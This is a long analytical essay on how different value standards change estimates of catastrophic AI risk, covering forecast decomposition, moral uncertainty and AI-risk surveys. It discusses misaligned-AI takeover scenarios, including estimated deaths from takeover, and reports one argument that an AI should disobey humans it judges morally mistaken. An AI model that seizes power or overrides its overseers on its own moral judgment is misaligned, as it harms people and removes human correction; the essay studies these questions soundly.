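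The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. It counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a median modelled probability of about 8% that the 2024 systems were conscious, down from a starting assumption of about 17%. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about such probabilities.

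That caution seems justified, because the choice of theory can matter more than the facts about the machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes five levels at which one could describe a system and look for consciousness. With equal confidence in all five levels, a reading of the evidence favourable to language models gives a 39.7% probability that they are conscious, while another reading gives 0.5%. Under the favourable reading, changing only the confidence in each level can move the probability from 79.3% to 9.9%. This gap will probably widen as AIs become more capable, since they will show more signs of consciousness at some levels but not at others.

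An AI that felt nothing might still matter morally if satisfying preferences has moral value, but it is also hard to tell what an AI prefers. The Digital Consciousness Model includes whether a system consistently prefers certain activities, and Shiller and colleagues note that the answer depends on what counts as a real preference. A chatbot that regularly chooses poetry over spreadsheets might want to write poetry, or it might only be repeating a pattern from its training.

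### Value on purpose and value by accident

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, objected that even if misaligned AIs are conscious, Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. A growing economy might produce some happy minds as a by-product, but Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the far future to come from people or AIs who set out to create it.

A civilisation might use 99% of its computing power for ordinary business and 1% for creating the best lives it can. If computing power produces 1,000 times as much well-being in the second use, the 1% will account for about 91% of the total. How much computing power each kind of ruler would devote to good lives, and how well they would choose those lives, then matters much more than how they would use the rest.

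Greenblatt thinks humans would probably do better on both counts. People will have a long time to reflect, with help from much smarter advisers, and he expects many thoughtful people to end up with values fairly close to his own. Trade would also help. If 90% of people mainly wanted status, they might spend their fortunes on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and the other 10% could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. He expects training to give AIs messier and more specific goals, probably about causing certain outcomes rather than having certain experiences. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might have such different ideas about which ones are good that it would get 100 times less value, by Greenblatt's standards, from the same computer.

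Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether people create it for themselves or for others, so selfish AIs could produce a lot of it, and a large population of AIs with modest incomes might even contain more well-being than a small population of very rich humans. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, and that ten billion people, however happy, would use the universe's resources very inefficiently. The same argument applies to selfish AIs, unless they want enormous numbers of descendants.

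Another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, used a simple model to argue for human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity would give your values a weight of one in 1,000. A misaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million would give them an expected weight of one in a million. Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us dread the next generation of humans, whose values will also differ from ours. Shah said it should worry us somewhat, but less, because future humans will share far more of our background than AIs will. He also suspects that some people become utilitarians because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs may not share these traits.

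Greenblatt's distinction between deliberate and accidental value is persuasive if some uses of a computer are thousands of times better than others. But it doesn't prove that humans would use computers better than misaligned AI would, and Greenblatt himself said that his points did not make a clear case against misaligned AI. If most humans never reflect, and those who do reach different conclusions, Barnett could still be right that a future run by misaligned AI would be about as good as one run by humans.

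### An empty universe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are much more pessimistic about what misaligned AIs would do. In an online supplement to the book, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they would welcome a future full of strange and happy minds, including artificial ones. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they think it would kill everyone alive and prevent that future.

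Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds. Most possible minds don't care about variety or about anyone else's welfare. If one gained absolute power, it would use every resource within reach for its own ends and prevent other civilisations from starting. People who value diversity therefore have reason not to give such a mind control, just as a tolerant society has reason not to give power to people who would end tolerance.

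In 2022 Soares put the chance that a universe run by a misaligned superintelligence would largely lack conscious experience at 90%. He describes such a universe in a parable about an engineer who takes comfort in the thought that an AI's goals will at least be complicated. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are complicated, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is watching them. The AI never had feelings, and it dismantled itself long ago to leave more resources for puppets.

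The parable's force depends on how likely one thinks its scenario is. Barnett could reply that an AI trained on human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds. The best answer is that a drive can resemble a human value under ordinary conditions but differ from it under extreme ones. For example, evolution gave us a taste for ripe fruit, and we used our technology to invent sweeteners with no food value. We can't tell from today's AIs whether their human-like values would survive a similar gain in power, because none of them has ever had the power to remake a planet.

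A more hopeful argument is that sufficiently intelligent AIs might discover what is good. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humans and AIs have a decent chance of coming to agree about moral truths if those truths are as objective as mathematical ones. AIs might also adopt the values that evolution gave humans. An AI that found a mistake in our morality would then be obliged to disobey us, so it could be misaligned because it was morally better than we are. Daniel might welcome that kind of misalignment. But the argument depends on the AI being a genuine moral agent that acts on the moral truths it finds, and an AI could understand those truths perfectly and still prefer puppets.

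### A small target

Even kind and conscious AIs might create only a tiny part of the value that they could. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best we could feasibly reach, whoever is in charge. They imagine a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, with no war and little suffering even among animals. If total well-being is what matters, a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times better than this world, which most people would call a utopia. Other mistakes could lose as much value. A civilisation might devote itself to art and learning when only experience matters, and so waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. Or it might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too, and so lose nearly all the value it could have had.

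They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because of the one low score. If there are five independent factors and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

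The result depends heavily on how many factors are included. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of them, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. It also objects that numbers between 0 and 1 can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a low score doesn't have to mean a bleak future, since a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might be our own world with all the misery removed.

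Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a great future to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a great future can be achievable even if very few possible futures are great, as long as someone aims for one. This supports Greenblatt's view that little value will arise by accident. It also means that a future run by humans could be nearly as disappointing as one run by AI if humans never aim for a great future either.

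### If the lives are bad

Some futures would be worse than an empty universe. The essay *Digital Minds* describes how a digital mind might live many lifetimes in a few hours, because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, and how such minds could quickly outnumber humans. If their lives were bad, the suffering could soon be enormous.

A misaligned AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor point out that animals evolved pain because it guides behaviour, so a superintelligence might give its workers something similar if that were the most efficient way to make them effective. Humans also evolved empathy because they needed each other, and an AI with no rivals might never have that need. But a mind clever enough to foresee damage may be able to avoid it without pain. One of Barnett's readers thought that stress and fear were more likely than pain to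 remain useful, and that AIs would spend far more time working than enjoying the results.

The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. Those who expected bad lives mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who ignored welfare. Some of these dangers come from human owners and might disappear if AIs were in charge. But AIs that copied our methods to build their own workers could recreate them.

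### Working out a figure

All of this can go into a rough calculation. Let 0% stand for a universe with no good or bad lives in it, and 100% for the best feasible future. The expected score of a future run by misaligned AIs is then

chance of experience × chance that the lives are good × share of achievable value

where each factor assumes that the ones before it have turned out well. Suppose the AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, conscious AIs have a 70% chance of good lives, and futures with good AI lives achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average. These numbers are only illustrations. Together they give 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 4.9%.

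Daniel's standard uses only the first two factors, because he asks whether the future holds good lives, not how close it comes to the best future. The product of those two factors is 49%, one percentage point below the 50% he started with. The next table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Score if low | Score if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
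| Chance of experience | 10% | 70% | 95% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Chance that the lives are good | 30% | 70% | 95% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| Share of achievable value | 0.1% | 10% | 80% | 0.05% | 39% |

The score depends most on the share of achievable value, which can change it about 800-fold. The chance of experience changes it less than tenfold, and the chance of good lives about threefold. Certainty that the AIs would be conscious and happy would only double the central score, to 10%. For someone who cares about the total value of the future, what the AIs would choose to build therefore matters more than whether they can feel.

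The average share can also hide wide variation between outcomes. If one in ten of the futures with good AI lives achieved 91% of the best feasible value and the rest achieved 1%, the average would be 10%. Nearly all the expected value would come from the rare cases in which the AIs aimed at something good and succeeded.

Whether replacing humans with AIs that score 4.9% would be a loss depends on how well humans would have done. If a human future would score 10%, the upper end of MacAskill's view, the AI future would be about half as good. If a human future would score only 2%, the AI future would be better. Christiano's 25% is a comparison of this kind, with an aligned future in place of a human one. The argument that great futures are a small target lowers the scores of both humans and AIs, so by itself it does little to settle which of them should be in charge. Greenblatt addresses that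 comparison directly by giving reasons to expect humans to aim better than AIs.

So far the calculation has treated bad lives as worth nothing. If the 30% of conscious AI futures with bad lives are instead as bad as the good ones are good, the score falls to 0.7 × (0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 10%), or 2.8%. MacAskill would give suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness. With a weight of four the score is −3.5%, and with a weight of ten it is about −16%. He also expects suffering to be less common than missed chances for happiness, which would raise the score. If the bad futures contained only a tenth as much suffering as the good ones contain happiness, a weight of four would leave the score at 4.1%.

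Once the score is negative, a higher chance that the AIs are conscious makes it worse. With a weight of four and bad futures as large as good ones, raising that chance from 70% to 95% moves the score from −3.5% to about −4.8%. Proof that the AIs felt nothing would be good news, because it would bring the score up to zero. Daniel's risk figure wouldn't reflect that improvement, because his standard counts an empty universe and a universe of misery as the same catastrophe.

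## Calculating one forecast under several value standards

Ruth and Daniel's forecast leaves out some futures they might care about. It doesn't mention a world where AIs rule kindly over comfortable humans, or one where humans survive but are miserable for ever. Suppose the two of them agree on a fuller forecast, with percentages invented for the sake of the arithmetic:

- A: humans flourish and stay in control, 50%
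- B: humans live well, but AIs govern for good, 15%
- C: AIs kill everyone and flourish, 10%
- D: AIs kill everyone and have no experience, 15%
- E: humans survive in permanent misery, 10%

The formula from the first section gives the risk under each value standard, here with c for "catastrophe" in place of w:

risk = Σ p(o) × c(o)

The table gives c for each outcome, 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and adds up the risk.

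| Outcome | Probability | Human-survival | Human-control | Existing-people | Impartial-welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Risk** | | **25%** | **50%** | **35%** | **25%** |

Some entries depend on details that the short descriptions leave out. B gets a 0 for impartial welfare only if the AIs in it aren't suffering. C, D and E get a 1 under the existing-people standard because the killing or the misery happens to people now alive. E gets a 1 for human control because people with any real power over their future would use it to end their misery.

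Ruth, who holds the human-survival standard, and Daniel, who holds the impartial-welfare standard, would both report a 25% risk of catastrophe. But D, at 15%, is the only outcome they both count as a catastrophe. Ruth's other ten percentage points come from C, which Daniel doesn't count, and Daniel's come from E, which Ruth doesn't count.

If research convinced both Daniel and Ruth that AIs are much less likely to have experiences, nine percentage points might move from outcome C to outcome D. Daniel's figure would rise from 25% to 34%. Ruth's would stay at 25% because everyone dies in both outcomes. The figures for human control and existing people would not change either.

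Suppose instead that engineers made AIs more likely to treat people kindly if they seize power, and that this moved half the probability of C and half the probability of D to B. The human-survival figure would halve to 12.5%, the existing-people figure would fall to 22.5%, and the impartial-welfare figure would fall to 17.5%. The human-control figure would stay at 50%, so someone who holds that standard would see no progress.

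### Splitting a disagreement into forecast and values

When two people report different risks, it helps to know how much of the gap comes from their forecasts and how much from their values. A method from demography can separate the two. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two such rates into a part due to the make-up of the population and a part due to the rates within each group.

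Kitagawa's method isn't limited to deaths. According to *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, it works whenever one quantity is the product of two others, one of which is usually a composition. A forecast is a composition, because it divides 100% among the outcomes, and c takes the place of the death rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write out the version that uses averages. For two people, 1 and 2, it becomes

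forecast part = Σ (p₁ − p₂) × (c₁ + c₂)/2

value part = Σ (c₁ − c₂) × (p₁ + p₂)/2

and the two parts add up exactly to the difference between their risk figures. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the same formula and reads its parts as counterfactuals. Here, the forecast part is the gap that would remain if two people used the same standard, halfway between their own, and disagreed only about what will happen.

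Let Ruth be person 1 and Omar be person 2. Omar holds the human-control standard and is more hopeful about AI than Ruth. Ruth reports 25% and Omar reports 30%.

| Outcome | Ruth's p | Omar's p | Ruth's c | Omar's c | Forecast part | Value part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15% | 10% | 0 | 1 | +2.5 | −12.5 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1 | +5 | 0 |
| D | 15% | 10% | 1 | 1 | +5 | 0 |
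| E | 10% | 5% | 0 | 1 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+15** | **−20** |

The five-point gap between them is the net result of two larger disagreements that partly cancel. Ruth's more pessimistic forecast raises her figure by 15 points relative to Omar's, and her narrower standard lowers it by 20. If Omar accepted Ruth's forecast but kept his own standard, his figure would rise to 50% and the gap would widen to 20 points.

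Value differences can also cancel out. Ruth and Daniel share a forecast, so the forecast part of their gap is zero. The value part is +10 for C and −10 for E, which also adds up to zero. Their values differ on outcomes with a combined probability of 20%, but the total doesn't show this. Anyone who publishes such a split should therefore give the parts for each outcome as well as the totals.

Using averages in the formula is a choice, because the split between forecast and standard depends on which one changes first. Suppose Ruth adopts Omar's forecast and then his standard. Her figure falls from 25% to 15%, then rises to 30%, so the forecast seems to account for a fall of 10 points and the standard for a rise of 15. If she adopts his standard first, her figure rises from 25% to 50%, then falls to 30%, so the standard seems to account for a rise of 25 points and the forecast for a fall of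 20. The formula averages the results of the two orders. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a group's contribution to a figure such as life expectancy depends on whether the group is added first or last. Averaging over the orders gives contributions that sum to the total.

Kitagawa also had a three-part version that keeps the interaction separate. Starting from Omar's 30%, Ruth's forecast alone would add 20 points and her standard alone would remove 15. Together they would give 35%, but her actual figure is 25%. The ten-point difference is the interaction, and it comes from B and E, which Ruth thinks are more likely than Omar does but doesn't count. Neither version is more correct, but readers need to know which one a writer has used.

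If the list of outcomes is too short, a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values. Suppose two people both hold Daniel's standard and disagree only about whether the AIs would have experiences. One assigns 10% to C and 15% to D, and the other assigns 1% and 24%. If a survey merges C and D into "AIs kill everyone, 25%", neither person can answer with a 0 or a 1. Their answers would have to be 0.6 and 0.96, the shares of that 25% in which the AIs feel nothing. The formula would then count the nine-point gap between their estimates as a difference in values, even though they hold the same standard. The remedy is to divide the outcomes until everyone can answer 0 or 1 for each.

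### Counting catastrophes or measuring losses

Ruth's 25% would be the same if the people in E were blissful instead of miserable, because her standard depends only on whether humans survive. She presumably doesn't want people to suffer forever. To express how bad she thinks each outcome is, she would need a scale of losses instead of a yes-or-no rule.

Let A have a loss of 0 and D a loss of 100. Ruth can place B on this scale by choosing the gamble between A and D that she considers exactly as good as getting B for certain. If she chooses an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of D, then B has a loss of 20. *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles like this to define amounts of value, with near-term extinction as the bad result. To score E, which she thinks is worse than D, Ruth can compare D for certain with a gamble between A and E. If she considers D exactly as bad as a two-thirds chance of E and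 a one-third chance of A, then E has a loss of 150.

The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss.

| Outcome | Probability | Ruth's loss | Daniel's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| D | 15% | 100 | 100 |
| E | 10% | 150 | 150 |
| **Expected loss** | | **41** | **30** |

Ruth and Daniel no longer seem to agree. The 11-point difference between their totals comes from B and C, which only Ruth counts as losses. E adds 15 points to Ruth's total, although it added nothing to her risk figure. If that surprises her, she may want to change her yes-or-no standard.

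An expected loss of 41 is a probability-weighted average, not a 41% chance of catastrophe, and it can exceed 100 if the worst outcomes are bad enough. It also depends on the benchmark, which here is A. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a more demanding benchmark, the best feasible future. It estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value by the value of the future if we avoid it. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for the chance and 10% for the value, which give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. The expected loss is therefore 92%, while a yes-or-no count of near-total losses would put the risk at 20%.

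Removing the 20% risk would recover only two points of that loss, because the futures saved would each be worth 10% of the best possible one. Making every surviving future as good as possible would recover 72 points, or 36 times as much. The remaining 18 points require both. MacAskill infers that improving the futures in which we survive is the larger problem, but admits that it may be much harder to make progress on.

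Expected loss is the better guide for choosing between actions because it distinguishes a disappointing outcome from a horrific one. Yes-or-no counting is easier to check when comparing forecasts. Some people can't use the loss scale at all. A person who thinks humans have a right to govern themselves may refuse to say what percentage of the future's value that right is worth, and "No Easy Eutopia" accepts that some reasonable moral views don't allow such comparisons.

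### When one person is unsure which standard is right

So far each person has held one standard with complete confidence. Many people don't. Suppose Mei puts 40% of her confidence in the human-survival standard, 20% in human control, 10% in existing people and 30% in impartial welfare. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and a natural response is to weight each figure by her confidence in the standard:

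0.4 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 35% + 0.3 × 25% = 31%

Mei's 31% is her probability that something will happen that counts as a catastrophe by the correct standard, whichever that is. This makes it different from the average of Ruth's and Daniel's figures in the first section, which was not anyone's estimate.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply the same idea to decisions in *Moral Uncertainty*. They defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, in which a person scores each option by how strongly each moral theory favours it, weights the scores by her confidence in the theories, and picks the option with the highest total. A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow only the theory she finds most likely. Under this rule, Mei would report 25%, the human-survival figure.

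One problem with My Favourite Theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, is that its result depends on how finely one divides the theories. If Mei had put 45% on human control and 40% on human survival, her favourite would be human control and she would report 50%. But human control comes in several versions, depending on whether governments, majorities or individuals must keep their power. If she split the 45% evenly among those three, human survival would become her favourite and she would report 25%, even though her views had not changed.

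Weighting avoids that problem but needs a common scale. Yes-or-no counting provides one by scoring every catastrophe as 1. In reaching 31%, Mei therefore assumes that comfortable life under AI rule is as bad by the human-control standard as everyone's death is by the human-survival standard. To weight losses by size instead, she would have to say how a loss of self-government on one theory compares with a loss of happiness on another, and it isn't clear what would make any answer true.

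The encyclopedia describes several attempts to solve this. One looks for common ground between the theories. If Mei is unsure whether humanity has value in itself or whether only the well-being of whoever exists has value, she can treat a happy life as worth the same on both views and ask how much humanity's own value would add. That seems sensible for Ruth and Daniel's disagreement, but it helps less with somebody who regards self-government as a right. Another approach rescales the theories so that each one's scores vary equally over all possible options, but there are infinitely many options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

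The rule used to combine moral theories can change the decision. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) imagines a government deciding on a pandemic lockdown, with 30% confidence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice and 20% in libertarianism. With the example's scores, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours a full lockdown. If the government instead gives each option points based only on its rank under each theory, it chooses a partial lockdown. If it picks the option whose worst score is the least bad, it chooses no lockdown.

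Using expected losses can also lead to fanaticism, where a theory dominates a person's decision even though they hardly believe it. Suppose Mei has 1% confidence in a standard that counts every life the universe could ever hold and so gives D a loss of one million. If D has a 15% probability, that standard adds 1,500 points to her expected loss, while Ruth's scores, with the remaining 99%, add about 41. Mei would in effect be following a view she considers almost certainly wrong. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that this problem comes from ordinary expected-value reasoning, so it isn't limited to moral uncertainty.

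Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose using a median, or a mean that leaves out the most extreme scores. Either would stop the 1% standard from dominating the result, but a median can also ignore a view held with 49% confidence, however terrible the outcome would be on that view. Limiting losses has a drawback too, because near the limit a person would care very little whether a disaster killed a billion people or ten billion. Yes-or-no counting is a crude limit of this kind, since a standard with 1% of Mei's confidence can add at most one percentage point to her risk figure.

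Van de Poel's main objection applies even if someone solves the problem of scales. Officials who impose a risk on people owe them reasons, and "this option had the highest weighted score" isn't a reason anyone can examine or dispute. Defenders of weighting can reply that we accept election results without a single shared reason for them. Van de Poel answers that elections have democratic legitimacy, which a calculation from one official's beliefs lacks. I find that convincing for published risk figures. Mei may use 31% to guide her own choices, but a reader would learn far more from her forecast, her four figures and her weights.

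### Christiano's figures from 2023

Real forecasts are seldom as tidy as the one with outcomes A to E. In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose work on good successors appeared in the previous section, answered several versions of the question about AI doom separately. They are a record of one researcher's guesses at that time, not a current forecast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists the figures:

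- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AIs that other AIs build
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years, made up of the 22%, the 9% from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia

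A headline could truthfully give Christiano's "p(doom)" as 20%, 22% or 46%. The figures overlap, so adding the three together would be a mistake. Subtraction turns them into separate outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within the ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, but most humans don't die in that time | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die from other causes | 9% |
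| Humanity messes up its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Even this table gives only a range for each standard. Under the human-survival standard, the risk over the ten years is between 9% and 20%, because Christiano labelled the 9% as extinction but the 11% includes takeovers in which some people survive. Under the human-control standard, the risk is at least 31%, from the takeovers and the extinctions, and reaches 46% if all the other failures also end human control of the future. Under the existing-people standard, it is at least 20% and could be as high as 46%, depending on how the survivors live.

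Christiano's breakdown doesn't cover the AIs' lives, so Daniel has to add a forecast of his own to get a figure. If he assumed that half the takeovers would lead to good AI lives, and that every other listed failure would be a catastrophe, his figure would be 11% + 9% + 15% = 35%.

The missing details also limit what a diagram can show. Readers drew charts in which probability flows from one outcome to the next, and "Graphical Representations" warns that some of those flows are guesses. For example, dividing 11% by 22% suggests that half of all takeovers kill most people within the first ten years. The total share would be higher if other takeovers did so later.

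### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt filled part of this gap in 2025 with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die on average, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

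Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. The largest is industrial growth. AIs with complete power might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect unless the AIs had some reason to keep them alive. A weak reason would be enough, because Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by less than a billionth.

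His estimate for this cause goes roughly as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or racing against each other.
3. So a slight motive exists and is enough in about 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, of takeovers.
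4. Some AIs would have a much stronger motive, and others might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances a little.
5. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

AIs might also want to kill people for its own sake, which Greenblatt thinks adds a 4% chance of extinction. People might also die in the takeover itself. If industrial growth doesn't wipe out humanity, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Together, these sources give about a 23% chance of extinction, close to his rounded 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 50%.

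The weakest assumption is that the AI would care slightly about people. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would buy only peaches, not spend 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that tiny share of resources, and that people often behave this way. Even a fairly strict utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This clarifies his assumption but doesn't show that AIs would have such a motive.

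Another reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If the chance is 15% and we keep Greenblatt's 20% chance that caring isn't enough, people would escape death from industrial growth in only 12% of takeovers. If growth killed everyone in the remaining cases, extinction would follow at least 88% of takeovers, instead of 25%.

Multiplying these estimates by Christiano's 22% for a takeover gives a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover with Greenblatt's estimate and about 19% with the reader's. The chance of losing control through takeover would be 22% in both cases, because it doesn't depend on these estimates. Multiplying figures from different people is valid only if they mean the same thing by "takeover", and Greenblatt's definition is narrow.

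Greenblatt counts as takeover only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He leaves out AIs that acquire power by trading with people and mostly keep their agreements, AIs controlled by some human group, and futures in which digital minds descended from humans hold a substantial share of power. Humanity could legally sell its influence piece by piece without a takeover in his sense. Omar, who holds the human-control standard, could still consider that a catastrophe, so the probability of takeover may be well below the risk he wants to know.

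Greenblatt also defines "extinction" narrowly. It must result from the takeover and happen within 300 years. It excludes cases in which people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. People who agree to become uploads, or would agree on reflection, don't count as dead. A person does count as dead if the AIs rewire her brain without consent so that she becomes someone very different, even if her body is healthy. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive would have to include the voluntary cases, and might exclude the rewired people.

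His average of 50% deaths also can't be used directly for the existing-people standard, which depends on whether most people die or end up badly off. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, the average death toll is 35%. About a third of people could die in each of those cases, which is never a majority. Alternatively, slightly over half could die in nearly 70% of those cases and nobody in the rest. The chance that a takeover kills most people could therefore be anything from 25% to almost 78%, before counting survivors who are badly off.

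Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, which AIs would control in either case, but much less reasonable under the existing-people standard. With a 22% chance of takeover and eight billion people alive, expected deaths are about 440 million if a takeover would kill 25% of people and nearly 1.6 billion if it would kill 90%.

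## Reading published surveys of AI risk

Christiano and Greenblatt each explained what their own figures meant. A survey usually turns the answers of dozens or thousands of people into one number, and readers can't ask those people which outcomes they had in mind. Four questions help in working out what such a number means:

1. Which outcomes did the question cover? "Extinction", "extinction or disempowerment" and "a catastrophe" are different events, and each may come with a deadline or a condition.
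2. Good or bad for whom? The question may concern people alive today, the human species, one country, or every being that can feel.
3. What could respondents read into the words? Answers are comparable only if people understood the question in the same way.
4. How did the organisers choose the respondents and combine their answers? A mean, a median and the share of people above 10% can give very different impressions of the same data.

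### One question, several value standards

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people let the organisers use their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, partly because nine people answered 70% or more.

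Some respondents explained how they interpreted the question. One did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence", even if humans as they exist today were gone. Reflected preferences are what people would want after careful thought. Another defined disempowerment as humanity losing control and few or none of its values surviving. This respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many human values, even if AIs make all the decisions.

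A third respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. This person separated the forecast from the value judgment, whereas the other two used their values to decide what counted as disempowerment.

These comments are direct evidence that people answered the same question under different value standards. Suppose two of them both forecast an 8% chance of extinction, a 7% chance that humans survive under AIs that ignore human values, and a 10% chance that humans survive under AIs that follow reflected human preferences. A literal reader would count all three outcomes and answer 25%, while the first respondent would count only the first two and answer 15%.

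Values probably don't explain the whole range from 5% to 95%, but nobody knows how much they do explain, because the organisers did not ask all 59 people how they understood "disempowerment". Without those answers, nobody can adjust the results for respondents' values the way a pollster adjusts for age. The same median could come from 59 people who counted every permanent loss of control or from 59 who counted only the losses they would regret. In the second case, the median under a literal reading would be at least 25% and could be far higher.

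The wording also left respondents to decide for themselves whether "human disempowerment" included an AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship in which a few humans hold all the power. In the same survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted people who work on existential risks to put more resources into this risk.

The sample was also unusual, since people who think AI is harmless rarely attend such a meeting. One critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of the thinking on these risks.

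Two surveys from 2021 show how much wording and sampling can matter even among specialists. In one, 44 people who worked on long-term AI issues estimated the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was 30%. In the other, 75 people estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, using Bostrom's 2013 definition, and their median estimate was 10%. The second median was lower even though the question covered more causes, including misuse of AI.

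The people who ran the two surveys suggested several explanations. "Less than it could have been" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have taken to mean extinction despite the definition. The first survey had a larger share of people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose mean answer was 80%. The second offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

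One reader of the first survey also couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant losing a large fraction of the future's value or a large absolute amount. If the future could be vast enough, losing a thousandth of its value would be drastic in absolute terms but trivial as a fraction.

### Extremely bad for humanity

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The group paid participants $50, and about 15% of the people it contacted took part. Researchers in industry were less likely to respond, but the team found no sign of a strong bias towards people with a special interest in the subject. Only about one in ten respondents had thought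 "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans.

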